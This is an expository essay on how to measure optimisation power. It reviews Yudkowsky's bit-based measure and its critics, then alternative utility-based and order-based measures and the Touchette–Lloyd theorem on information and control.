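High scores can also come with small gains. In the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong considers an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and says that such an AI need not be feared. A reader answered that little improvement is then possible in that direction, which is a fact about the problem rather than a flaw in the measure. For example, suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. The first bit is enough to get 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

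### Easy problems with high scores

Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but if we count all possible worlds equally, the first press could score hundreds of bits and the second perhaps one or two. The critic who devised this case objects that the measure depends only on where an agent ends up, not on how it got there. By the same measure, someone who likes nothing better than watching television at home would have enormous optimisation power.

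Random pressing is a more sensible baseline here. A person who cannot read the labels would press the better button half the time, so the best possible world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. With a suitable baseline, a taco in the desert would also score more than a taco in Berkeley. The critic anticipates this answer and objects that working out how likely a taco is in each place is nearly the whole problem of saying which tasks are hard.

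Shane Legg argues that the size of a target does not show how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slopes lead the wrong way. For example, suppose lists of whole numbers between −500 and 500 are ranked by how close they are to all zeros. The best list of three numbers scores 30 bits and the best list of 300 scores 2,990, but one line of code can print either.

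Two problems can even have the same score when one is trivial and the other may be intractable. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Nobody knows a method that solves every large satisfiability problem quickly. But if each problem has one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, solving either scores 100 bits, so a pocket calculator that subtracts gets the same score as a machine that could quickly solve any satisfiability problem of that size.

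In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), a reader called Toby asked for exact examples and gave two. Both tasks require a string of ten million 0s and 1s. In the first, neighbouring digits must match. In the second, the string must be a music file that plays a nice song. Only two strings solve the first task, all 0s and all 1s, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings would play a nice song, so a song scores less, though a million times as many solutions would lower the score by just 20 bits. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, while the second needs something like a composer. Toby also brought up the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If its answer also took ten million digits and only two answers were acceptable, solving it would score the same as printing ten million 0s.

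Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who already sees the answer. The reader has invented the short program without noticing any effort. A duller mind might struggle over every digit, and another might find it very easy to sing in music files. The first task really is harder for a searcher who tries random strings and learns only whether each one is right or wrong.

Another reader objected that this changes the problem. With a right-or-wrong tester, the searcher can only guess, and would need about 2⁹,⁹⁹⁹,⁹⁹⁹ guesses to find a solution. If the tester reports how many neighbouring digits differ, the searcher can repair the string one place at a time and finish within ten million tries. A tester that graded songs would help a composer much less. The objection seems right to me because few agents worth measuring search blindly, although Yudkowsky's reply does show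 that the score correctly describes the difficulty of blind search.

Yudkowsky distinguishes how difficult a problem feels, how much optimisation power an agent exerts in solving it and how much intelligence the agent uses. People don't find it difficult to keep their hearts beating, for instance, although the brainstem and networks of genes constantly work to keep the body in a narrow range of states. He also says that a program that plays provably perfect draughts from the standard opening position is a maximally powerful optimiser for that game, however mechanically it works.

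Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had offered the bits as a measure of a mind's power. A very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score, and Legg sees no reasonable sense in which that makes it a powerful mind. He thinks only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny this. According to the theorem, every search method does equally well on average over all possible problems, because any structure that helps a method in one problem hurts it in another. Only the size of the target would then matter. But agents do not face all possible problems equally often, and the problems they do face have many slopes and regularities that a good method can use.

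### Luck

Someone who wins a lottery by picking six numbers out of 49 has achieved an outcome with a probability of 1 in 13,983,816, which scores 23.7 bits. Buying the ticket was still a bad bet, since tickets on average return less than they cost. One of Armstrong's readers concludes that scoring people by the outcomes they achieve is the same mistake as crediting every good result to good reasoning. The reader would rather judge a process by its worst or average result from many different starting points.

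Armstrong answers that winning the lottery and buying a ticket are different achievements. Anyone who could choose to win would be right to do so and would deserve the score, but a real player can only choose a gamble. If the only options are to buy a ticket or keep the money, and buying has the lower expected utility, then buying scores 0 bits. Repeated play gives a similar result, because a player who buys one ticket for every draw averages only about 0.0000017 bits per ticket.

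Bad luck can hide skill in the same way. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a puzzle with eight equally likely positions: one is best, one is second best and six are tied for last. A machine that reaches the second-best position twice and the best once scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. If the machine actually reaches the best position nine times in ten and the second-best otherwise, its long-run average is 2.9 bits, and three runs this poor or worse would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

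The commenter also finds it odd that a machine which always solves the puzzle should score 3 bits after one run and 6 after two, as if it had become stronger. The proposed solution is to call what an agent exerts on a particular occasion "optimisation pressure", and the average pressure expected over repeated runs "optimisation power". Only pressure adds up from one run to the next. Someone might exert a trillion bits of pressure over the life they actually live, but average only a million if we could rerun the world from their birth with small changes. We can't do that, so we usually have to estimate a person's power from many separate tasks.

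### Effort

Yudkowsky's definition does not mention time or resources. Tyler points out that the best optimiser is then usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Given unlimited time, it finds the best outcome in any finite space. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he complains that the measure gives the highest score to a brain-dead algorithm.

Armstrong replied that the score depends on outcomes, and outcomes have deadlines. If people are going to destroy an AI within a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer, it scores 0. Exhaustive search gets the highest score only if it has unlimited time. Tyler accepted that this largely answered his objection, but pointed out that the same program now has different scores for different time limits. For example, by the formula for best-of-*N* selection, a program that tests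 a billion candidates per second in a space with no structure averages about 40 bits in ten minutes and 59 bits in ten years. Armstrong accepts this too. He assigns scores only to complete systems, including their hardware and power supply, and not to algorithms alone.

Tyler also complained that the measure does not count how many trials an optimiser needs, or how many of them must happen one after another. If two systems each need a thousand trials, and one can run them all at once while the other has to wait for each result before choosing the next, the second takes a thousand times as long. He would compare optimisers by the time and cost they need to reach a solution. He also asked why anyone would call the number a "power", when it seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem.

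In physics, power is a rate, and a commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* proposed counting bits per second. This would penalise slow searches, but it would also make the score proportional to the computer's speed. According to the same discussion, speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky's main reply to these cases, in his essay of the same name, is that intelligence is *efficient cross-domain optimisation*. To judge an agent's intelligence, we have to compare the bits of optimisation it achieved with the resources it used, and look at how well it does on many kinds of problem.

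The resources include time, computing power, memory, senses and limbs. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises the proposal as dividing optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the optimisation that went into the system earlier. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who wanted to measure a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that people should regard lines of code as spent rather than produced. A machine that needs more memory to get the same result is less efficient, and so less intelligent. The idiot king used a treasury and an army of builders to get his bridge, and the exhaustive search used ten years of computing.

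The second part of the definition concerns breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. A honeycomb may score very many bits against random arrangements of wax, but we can't tell from that score that the bee couldn't build a dam. Likewise, the village idiot's password opens only one account, and a program that always prints 0 fails when someone wants the largest number instead.

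Yudkowsky also compares an asteroid with a tiger. An asteroid heading for Earth could do immense damage, but given enough warning, people could deflect it with a can of black paint, and it would not steer back onto its course. A tiger follows a person who runs or dodges, and waits below if the person climbs a tree. But it cannot counter an armoured tank or a piece of poisoned meat, which lie outside the domain it can learn about. When one reader objected that people also have blind spots and fall for bad investments, Yudkowsky answered that a person can at least understand the trick and fight back.

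No agent can be good in every domain. Yudkowsky cites the no-free-lunch theorems and describes the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", meaning worlds orderly enough to learn about. Toby asked which problems belong in the comparison, since it can't include all of them. The definition does not settle this, so two people who choose different problems can rank the same two agents differently.

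The division is also hard to defend. One reader imagines a supercomputer that thinks like a child in the third year of school and a phone that thinks like a child in the second year, using a thousandth of the resources. Dividing by resources would probably rate the phone far higher, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Hanson said that simply dividing by resources made little sense. He would rather use a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input, and ask how much the output changes when one input changes. The hard part is then deciding which of the inputs and features count as intelligence.

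In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing optimisation power by the computation used was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both get 40 bits per trillion, but he doubts that they are equally well designed. Blind search supports his doubt, because a blind searcher would need about a trillion times as many operations to get 40 more bits, while the second mind needed only twice as many as the first.

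He is not convinced by production functions either. Economists can use market prices to compare unlike inputs and outputs, but someone has to set the prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will set them badly. Market prices also can't measure how intelligent the economy itself is, because a more powerful system might value the same resources very differently. And much of what minds use and produce has no common unit. If someone writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, it is unclear how much they have used or made.

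Yudkowsky says that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That would be enough for Armstrong's example, because we could compare the bridges that the king and the peasant would build with the same treasury and builders. A partial ordering would not produce a number, however, and Yudkowsky admits that with his definition he gives up on an operational test of intelligence.

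### From an improbable outcome to an agent

In all the cases above, we know who or what the agent is. Yudkowsky also wants to infer from an improbable outcome that an agent brought it about.

Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin does this once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and a coin that always lands heads does it every time. *Draft: Detecting optimization* treats such a case with Bayes' theorem, which says to multiply the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. If one coin in a thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin before the flips, and about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the trick coin afterwards.

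Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion as the earlier argument from description length, that a special explanation for a random-looking sequence gains nothing. If one coin in a thousand is bound to land in some fixed sequence of 20 flips, and all 1,048,576 sequences are equally likely, the prior probability of a coin with this particular sequence is 1,048,576 times smaller than one in a thousand. Observing the sequence multiplies the odds of such a coin by the same number, so the odds remain 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. The same reasoning applies to lottery numbers. Yudkowsky would give a very low prior probability to the hypothesis that the lottery "wanted" one particular set of six numbers on one particular day.

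The always-heads coin passes this test, but a simple regularity explains its behaviour without any preferences. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to talk about goals when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict where it will end up. The friend driving to the airport takes another road if someone closes the first, whereas the coin stays tails up if someone puts it on a table that way.

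A reader asked whether the principle of least action, a law of physics, is infinitely intelligent. In simple cases, the law says that a moving object takes the path that minimises a quantity called the action. On a continuum of possible paths, an exact minimum scores infinitely many bits. But the equations of motion predict the same path step by step, so supposing that the planets want to minimise their action gains us nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that whether it helps to suppose a goal depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human's every movement as if the human were a machine, without mentioning the human's goals.

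We can calculate the gain in description length for the friend. Suppose that the city has 1,024 districts, so that it takes 10 bits to record where a drive ends if all districts are equally likely. A list of 20 drives then takes 200 bits. Alternatively, we could use 15 bits to state that the driver has a fixed destination and 10 more to name the airport's district. If we expect the driver to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each success then takes only 0.07 bits to record, and each failure about 14.3. For 19 successes and one failure, the total is about 41 bits. Describing the goal takes 25 bits, so including it makes the record of a single drive longer than the original 10 bits. The record becomes shorter with the goal than without it after three successful drives.

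Hanson worried that we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of *some* preference, unless we had a narrow enough idea of which preferences were likely. Yudkowsky answered that most of the systems we call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we observe them, and that similar systems, such as two humans, often want similar things. An observer can therefore infer a goal from some outcomes and use it to predict others. If the predictions fail, the inferred goal probably just described past accidents.

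One flick of Yudkowsky's world-saving switch would not be enough to show what the person who flicked it wanted. A reader wondered whether another mind might think the person wanted to emit a photon of waste heat and hit the switch by accident. Both goals fit what happened. To tell them apart, we could let the person choose between saving the world without emitting the photon and emitting the photon without saving the world.

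Sometimes we can detect optimisation without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space, with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents. We could recognise that the cables are a very good way to move electricity, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for.

Even with a plausible goal, the score does not measure the strength of the evidence, as in the case of the 10-bit result from an optimiser known to reach 100 bits. The commenter who raised that case compares Yudkowsky's reasoning to a common misuse of p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

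The commenter guesses that Yudkowsky's inference works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits. We can check this for scores between 0 and 100. On a continuum without ties, chance exceeds *b* bits with a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, which gives a probability density of 2⁻ᵇ ln 2 at *b*. The optimiser's density is 1/100 throughout, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{1/100}{2^{-b}\ln 2} \approx \frac{2^b}{69.3}.$$

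The evidence for an optimiser doubles with each bit, as Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests, but from a much lower starting level. A 10-bit result favours the optimiser by about 15 to 1, and a 1-bit result favours chance by about 35 to 1. A score of about 6.1 bits is equally likely under both hypotheses. Knowing more about the optimiser can change the ratio completely. Suppose that Kasparov almost always reaches positions that random play would match once in 2¹⁰⁰ games. A position that random play would match once in 1,024 games then suggests that someone other than Kasparov is playing.

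## Mathematical results on alternative measures

An agent often has to choose between gambles rather than outcomes, and the gamble with the higher average score in bits can have the lower expected utility. For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline probability of one third. One action secures the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is 0.58 bits. Another is a coin flip between the worst outcome and the best. Its expected utility is 2, but it averages 0.79 bits, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0.

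Comparing both with chance does not help. A random result here has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The coin flip has a lower expected utility than this but averages more bits, while securing the middle outcome has a higher expected utility but scores fewer bits.

Averaging bits wrongly treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the middle one is 37 per cent of the way from worst to best when measured in bits, but 75 per cent of the way by the agent's own utilities.

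The example comes from MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who in 2023 tried to derive a measure of optimisation from utilities, much as Claude Shannon had derived a measure of information from probabilities.

### Mixtures of outcomes

Armstrong had already met this difficulty when he asked whether optimisation power is a kind of entropy. He used the problem with eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, and imagined an agent with an even chance of getting X4 (1 bit) or X7 (3 bits). The entropy of such a mixture is the average entropy of its parts, plus 1 bit for the uncertainty about which part occurs. Applied to optimisation power, that rule gives 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as getting X7 for certain, which can't be right because the agent gets the worse outcome, X4, half the time.

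Without the extra bit, the gamble scores 2 bits, the same as getting X6 for certain. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X6, yet both still score 2 bits. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus 1, X6 becomes far better than the gamble, but both scores remain 2 bits.

Armstrong then added every possible mixture of the eight outcomes to the outcome space, weighting them all equally. Almost no mixture is as good as X7 for certain, so X7 scores infinity. Averaging scores then no longer works, because a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of X7 and otherwise X0 also averages infinity, even though nearly every other mixture is better.

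One of his readers saw no reason to average. We can instead rank the mixtures by expected utility and score each by the share of mixtures that are at least as good. In the three-outcome example, a quarter of all mixtures have an expected utility of 3 or more, so securing the middle outcome scores 2 bits. Two thirds have an expected utility of 2 or more, so the coin flip scores 0.58 bits, which puts the two in the right order. But the score depends on giving equal weight to every mixture, and Armstrong was uncomfortable with listing mixtures as outcomes. On a Bayesian view, a mixture just describes someone's uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

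### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approached the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure should do. Let *M*(*P*, *A*, *u*) be the score, where *P* is the baseline distribution, *A* is the distribution of outcomes that the agent's action produces and *u* is the utility function. They assume a finite number of outcomes and write down six formal requirements:

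- Continuity: *M* changes smoothly, without jumps, as *P*, *A* or *u* changes.
- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change *M*.
- Invariance under translation: adding the same number to every utility does not change *M*.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: *M* is 0 if *A* and *P* have the same expected utility.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with a higher expected utility has a higher *M*.
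- Convex-linearity: if an agent picks one of two actions by chance, *M* is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

The two invariance requirements come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Its choices do not determine the zero or the unit of that function, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Convex-linearity holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and *M* is the average of those scores.

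A measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility with a new zero and a new unit. To prove this, start from convex-linearity, which makes *M* the average of some score *v*(*x*) for each outcome *x*. Now treat *v* as a utility function. By strict monotonicity, any gamble with a higher average of *u* also has a higher average of *v*, so the two functions rank gambles in the same way. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that *v* = α*u* + β, with α positive. An agent that leaves the baseline as it was must score 0, so β has to be minus α times the baseline's expected utility. This leaves

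$$M(P, A, u) = \alpha \,[E_A(u) - E_P(u)],$$

where *E* stands for expected utility. The factor α can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action, and it must halve if all utilities double.

The theorem has to exclude an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because the scaling requirement keeps *M* unchanged as any utility function shrinks towards indifference, while continuity would require *M* to approach 0.

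A measure of this kind always ranks two actions in the same order as expected utility and preserves the ratios between gains. Only α can still be chosen. For instance, dividing the gain by the difference between the best and worst utilities gives a score of 0.17 for securing the middle outcome and −0.08 for the coin flip.

The two authors add a seventh, informal requirement that a measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to get by thinking about utilities directly. Information does this for probabilities, whereas odds are only another way of writing them. The authors consider their theorem only moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements, because a cleverly chosen α might still be interesting.

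An alternative measure would also have to be unaffected by outcomes that have no chance of happening. Dividing by the range of utilities does not meet this requirement. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −96, the range grows from 4 to 100 and the score for securing the middle outcome drops from 0.17 to 0.007. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, a variation on an idea from one of Altair's readers, avoids this because outcomes with zero probability do not affect the standard deviation. But if the baseline gives a single outcome a probability of 1, the standard deviation is 0 and the score is undefined.

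One reader questioned the requirements, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimisation power than a menial job just because it might bring in less money. MacDermott thought it reasonable to measure how difficult a result is to achieve, but said that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. On that view, being able to rob people isn't very impressive in someone who neither enjoys it nor earns much from it.

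The list also omits Shannon's requirement that the amounts of information from independent events add up. The paper suggests working on an equivalent for optimisation. For independent problems whose utilities add, however, such a rule conflicts with the requirements already on the list. Suppose an agent gains 2 units of utility in one problem and loses 3 in another. Its total expected utility falls, so its combined score must be negative. If we double the utilities in the first problem, the agent gains 4 and loses 3, so the combined score must be positive. But under the scaling requirement both separate scores stay the same, so their sum cannot change. The separate scores don't reflect how much the agent cares about each problem, which determines whether the gain outweighs the loss.

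### Measures that give up a requirement

Yudkowsky's score, averaged over outcomes, meets the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity but none of the other three. For example, it jumps when a slightly worse outcome improves enough to tie with the one achieved.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried to repair it by weighting outcomes by utility. Instead of the baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as *x*, they use the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes. They count utility upwards from the worst outcome, *w*, so that the choice of zero does not matter:

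$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} P(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}{\sum_{y} P(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}$$

The formula was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score if it is nearly as good as the best. But the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best always scores 0. An outcome's score can also fall when its utility rises. In the eight-outcome problem, X7 scores 2 bits, but if its utility rises to ten trillion, nearly all of the baseline's expected utility comes from X7 and its score falls almost to 0.

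The authors also rejected the formula because it is sensitive to a terrible outcome that cannot happen. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability to the three-outcome example raises the score for the middle outcome from 0 to 0.58 bits and the score for the best from 0.81 to 1.58. Such an outcome raises scores, although the authors write that it can make them arbitrarily low. The worse the added outcome, the closer the scores rise to Yudkowsky's original ones, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from the impossible one. One reader proposed measuring utility from the status quo instead of the worst outcome, but if the status quo means the baseline's expected utility, the formula's denominator is 0. The weighted formula fails the same three requirements as Yudkowsky's.

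In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair proposed a measure based on change over time. He objected that orderings hide how much better or worse an agent's outcome could have been. Two agents might achieve the same utility, with the same share of outcomes above them, but one agent's result is less impressive if much higher utilities were available to it, and more impressive if it avoided much worse disasters.

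He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility *E* is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted constant optimisation power to make *E* grow exponentially, because optimisers can use their gains to improve themselves. The rate of change alone, d*E*/d*t*, has the right sign, but a constant rate produces only steady growth. Dividing by *E* produces exponential growth, but an agent whose expected utility is negative and falling would get a positive score. He therefore arrived at

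$$\frac{dE/dt}{|E|}.$$

For a single action, the equivalent is the change in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. In the three-outcome example, securing the middle outcome then scores 0.29 and the coin flip scores −0.14, which ranks them correctly. But adding 1 to all three utilities, which changes none of the agent's choices, reduces the scores to 0.20 and −0.10. The measure is therefore not invariant under translation, and it is undefined when the baseline's expected utility is 0.

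Altair called the absolute value ad hoc and looked for a natural zero of utility to justify it. An optimiser with no resources can't do anything, so perhaps that state has a utility of 0. He recognised that this would go beyond von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, in which utility has no natural zero. One commenter preferred to keep d*E*/d*t* because an agent that improves itself is becoming more powerful, so exponential growth in utility should count as growing rather than constant power. *What is optimization power, formally?* describes Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive.

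A measure based on codes does produce bits. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) starts from the fact that an efficient code uses short descriptions for common events and long ones for rare events. If a model gives outcome *x* a probability of *q*(*x*), the best code for that model describes *x* in −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits. Wentworth then deliberately chooses a model that is wrong about the world, in which the outcomes the agent likes are probable. If the agent wants a house, building one out of a pile of timber shortens the description of the world in that model's code.

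Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a model by setting

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}},$$

where α is any positive number. With α = 1, the three outcomes have probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and descriptions of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Securing the middle outcome therefore needs 1.64 bits, the coin flip needs 2.64 on average and the baseline 2.31. The first action saves 0.67 bits and the second wastes 0.33.

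These savings are exactly the gains in expected utility. With α = 10, they would be ten times larger, and the agent's preferences don't determine α. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the number of bits has no meaning beyond expected utility, and that the measure is no longer invariant under positive scaling. One reader thought that real systems might supply the missing scale. If an agent usually, but not always, takes the better option, its mistakes show how large a difference in utility has to be before the agent responds. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure for artificial agents, fits a parameter of this kind to behaviour.

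Wentworth's version does help with understanding agents, which was his main interest. The average description length is the entropy of the outcome plus the KL divergence of the agent's distribution from the model. An agent can therefore shorten it by making the outcome more predictable or by making the world look more like the model. In the three-outcome example, both actions have a divergence of 1.64 bits from the model. The coin flip's average description is 1 bit longer only because its result is uncertain.

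Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies agency, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and meets the other five requirements. It starts from how much an action disturbs the world, whatever anyone's goals are, and then counts only the disturbance that was needed. The score is the smallest KL divergence between the baseline *P* and any distribution *P*′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the agent's:

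$$\min_{P' :\, E_{P'}(u) \,\ge\, E_A(u)} D(P \,\|\, P')$$

An agent that secures the middle outcome rules out the other two, which makes the divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *A*) infinite. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the three outcomes give the same expected utility, 3, with a divergence of only 0.14 bits. The agent scores 0.14 bits because the measure counts only the divergence needed to reach that expected utility.

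If an action lowers expected utility, this formula gives 0. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extended it by subtracting the smallest divergence *D*(*A* ‖ *P*′) needed to bring expected utility back to the baseline, which gives the coin flip a score of −0.02. The table shows the complete measure for two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad.

| Chance of the good outcome with the agent | Average optimisation power | Garrabrant's measure, extended |
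|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| 1/4 | 0.25 bits | −0.19 bits |
| 1/2 | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 3/4 | 0.75 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.99 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | infinity |

An agent that leaves the probability of success at one half scores 0, as it should. But an agent that guarantees success scores infinity, because the divergence is infinite when the agent gives zero probability to a bad outcome that has probability one half under the baseline. Yudkowsky's world-saving switch, which scores 1 bit on his own measure, would therefore score infinitely many bits on this one.

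Other notions of disturbance are possible, such as swapping the two distributions and minimising *D*(*P*′ ‖ *P*) instead. A three-in-four chance of success then scores 0.19 bits and certain success scores 1 bit. Any agent that is certain to get the best outcome scores the same as it does on Yudkowsky's measure, so X7 in the eight-outcome problem again scores 3 bits. The drawback arises when a good outcome has zero probability under the baseline. If reaching the agent's expected utility requires that outcome, the swapped version gives infinity for even a small chance of it, while Garrabrant's version gives a finite score to anything short of certainty.

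### Orderings or utilities

All four alternatives use utilities, but Altair later decided that a measure of optimisation should not. His *Draft introduction to optimization* defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and stresses that the ordering is not a utility function. Utilities are for choosing between gambles, and many optimising systems never choose. A ball rolls to the bottom of a crater without comparing risks. In natural selection, mutations arise at random, and some of the organisms that carry them die. Altair reserves utility functions for agents, which he considers a special kind of optimiser.

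To address the problem of positive scores for chance results, he also measures the change between two times by subtracting the earlier state's score from the later one's. A system that moves from X4 to X6 gains 1 bit, one that moves back loses 1 bit, and one that stays where it is scores 0. The scores for successive periods add up to the score for the whole period.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by Dovetail, argues for using orderings because a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more of reality. But it acknowledges that an ordering shows only whether a system is moving up the ordering. To compare how strongly two systems optimise, we usually also need a probability measure, or even a utility function.

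Some readers doubted that the line between agents and other optimisers is so clear. One described gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce a measure of error, as a local form of utility minimisation. MacDermott imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and suggested that those frequencies might serve as something like utilities. But he noted that it would be rather circular to derive a utility function from what a system usually does and then use it to measure how well the system does.

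*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that an ordering of states alone cannot rank an agent that reaches the best state half of the time and the third best otherwise against one that reaches either the second best or the fourth best. This is slightly overstated, because the ordering is enough if the second agent reaches the second-best state no more than half of the time. The first agent is then at least as likely to meet any standard ("at least second best", "at least third best" and so on), so it is better whatever the utilities are. But if the second agent reaches the second-best state nine times in ten, the answer depends on the utilities.

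The natural repair is to convert the ordering into bits with a baseline distribution and add up each agent's expected bits over time, which makes optimisation the same as maximising a reward, with bits as the reward. The critic then asks what the ordering has contributed. The three-outcome example strengthens this objection. Because the bits come from the baseline and the ranking, they can put the middle outcome much closer to the worst than the agent does, so they may be a reward the agent would not choose.

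Even without chance, it is hard to score a system that passes through many states, because an ordering can pick out the best, worst or median state but can't average them. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the last would exclude any agent that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. A second *Draft* by Altair treats this pattern of a dip followed by a steep climb as a possible sign that a system contains an agent. Altair replies to the critic that only the final state matters. If an agent values having experienced something, its memory of the experience is part of the final state, so the ordering can take that into account. This approach still requires someone to choose when to measure the final state.

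Orderings are enough for Altair's deterministic systems, in which a known state either rises or falls, but they can rank agents whose results depend on chance only when one agent is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level. Yudkowsky's score for plans and Kosoy's measure for policies both rank by expected utility but are still expressed in bits. Both therefore give the correct ranking in the three-outcome example, provided that the baseline gives some weight to plans or policies between the two being compared.

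## Mathematical results on how much steering information makes possible

How much an agent must know to steer depends on what its actions can do. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the agent can force Yudkowsky's world-saving switch into the good position, which he labels 1. It removes one bit of uncertainty without checking the switch's position first, because forcing a switch that is already at 1 does no harm.

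Now suppose the agent can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If both positions are equally likely, the chance of disaster is one half whether the agent flips the switch, leaves it alone or tosses a coin to decide. To be sure of saving the world, the agent must first observe the switch's position, which takes one bit of information.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, illustrate a general limit on control with a system that an agent can either flip or leave alone. The agent needs information because flipping is reversible. Each final position comes from a different initial one, so any uncertainty about the initial position becomes uncertainty about the final one. Forcing the system into one position sends both initial positions to the same final one, and the lost entropy has to go elsewhere, as with Yudkowsky's photon.

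### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let *X* be the state of a system before an agent acts, *A* the action and *Y* the state afterwards. A blind agent chooses *A* without any information about *X* (open-loop control), while a sighted agent's choice can depend on *X* (closed-loop control). The mutual information *I*(*X*; *A*) is the average number of bits by which learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the initial state. It is 0 for a blind agent.

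By the theorem, the entropy reduction that any agent achieves satisfies

$$H(X) - H(Y) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A),$$

where *H* is entropy and Δ*H*(blind) is the largest entropy reduction that a blind agent could achieve.

An agent needs no mutual information to remove 1 bit of entropy from the switch it can force, because the blind maximum is already 1 bit. The flip-or-leave switch has a blind maximum of 0, so removing 1 bit requires at least 1 bit of mutual information. With less information, the agent can still remove some of the entropy. For example, a gauge that shows the switch's position correctly nine times in ten gives the agent 0.53 bits. If the agent flips the switch whenever the gauge reads 0, the switch ends up at 1 nine times in ten. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction equal to the information from the gauge.

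We can see why the theorem holds by sorting many runs of a sighted agent by the action it took. Within each group, the agent does no better than a blind agent that always takes that action, so entropy falls by at most the blind maximum. Sorting also reduces uncertainty about the initial state by *I*(*X*; *A*) on average, and this is the only further reduction available. Putting the groups back together can only add uncertainty about the final state.

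The groups usually start from different distributions of states than the runs as a whole, so the blind maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution, as it does in the form of the theorem from Touchette and Lloyd (2001), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Without this condition, the inequality can fail. For example, a lock has 32 settings, numbered from 0 to 31. If the agent enters the current setting, the lock moves to 0. Otherwise, it jumps at random to one of the other 31 settings. The lock starts at one of two settings, with equal chances. A sighted agent always gets it to 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind agent guesses wrong half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5.

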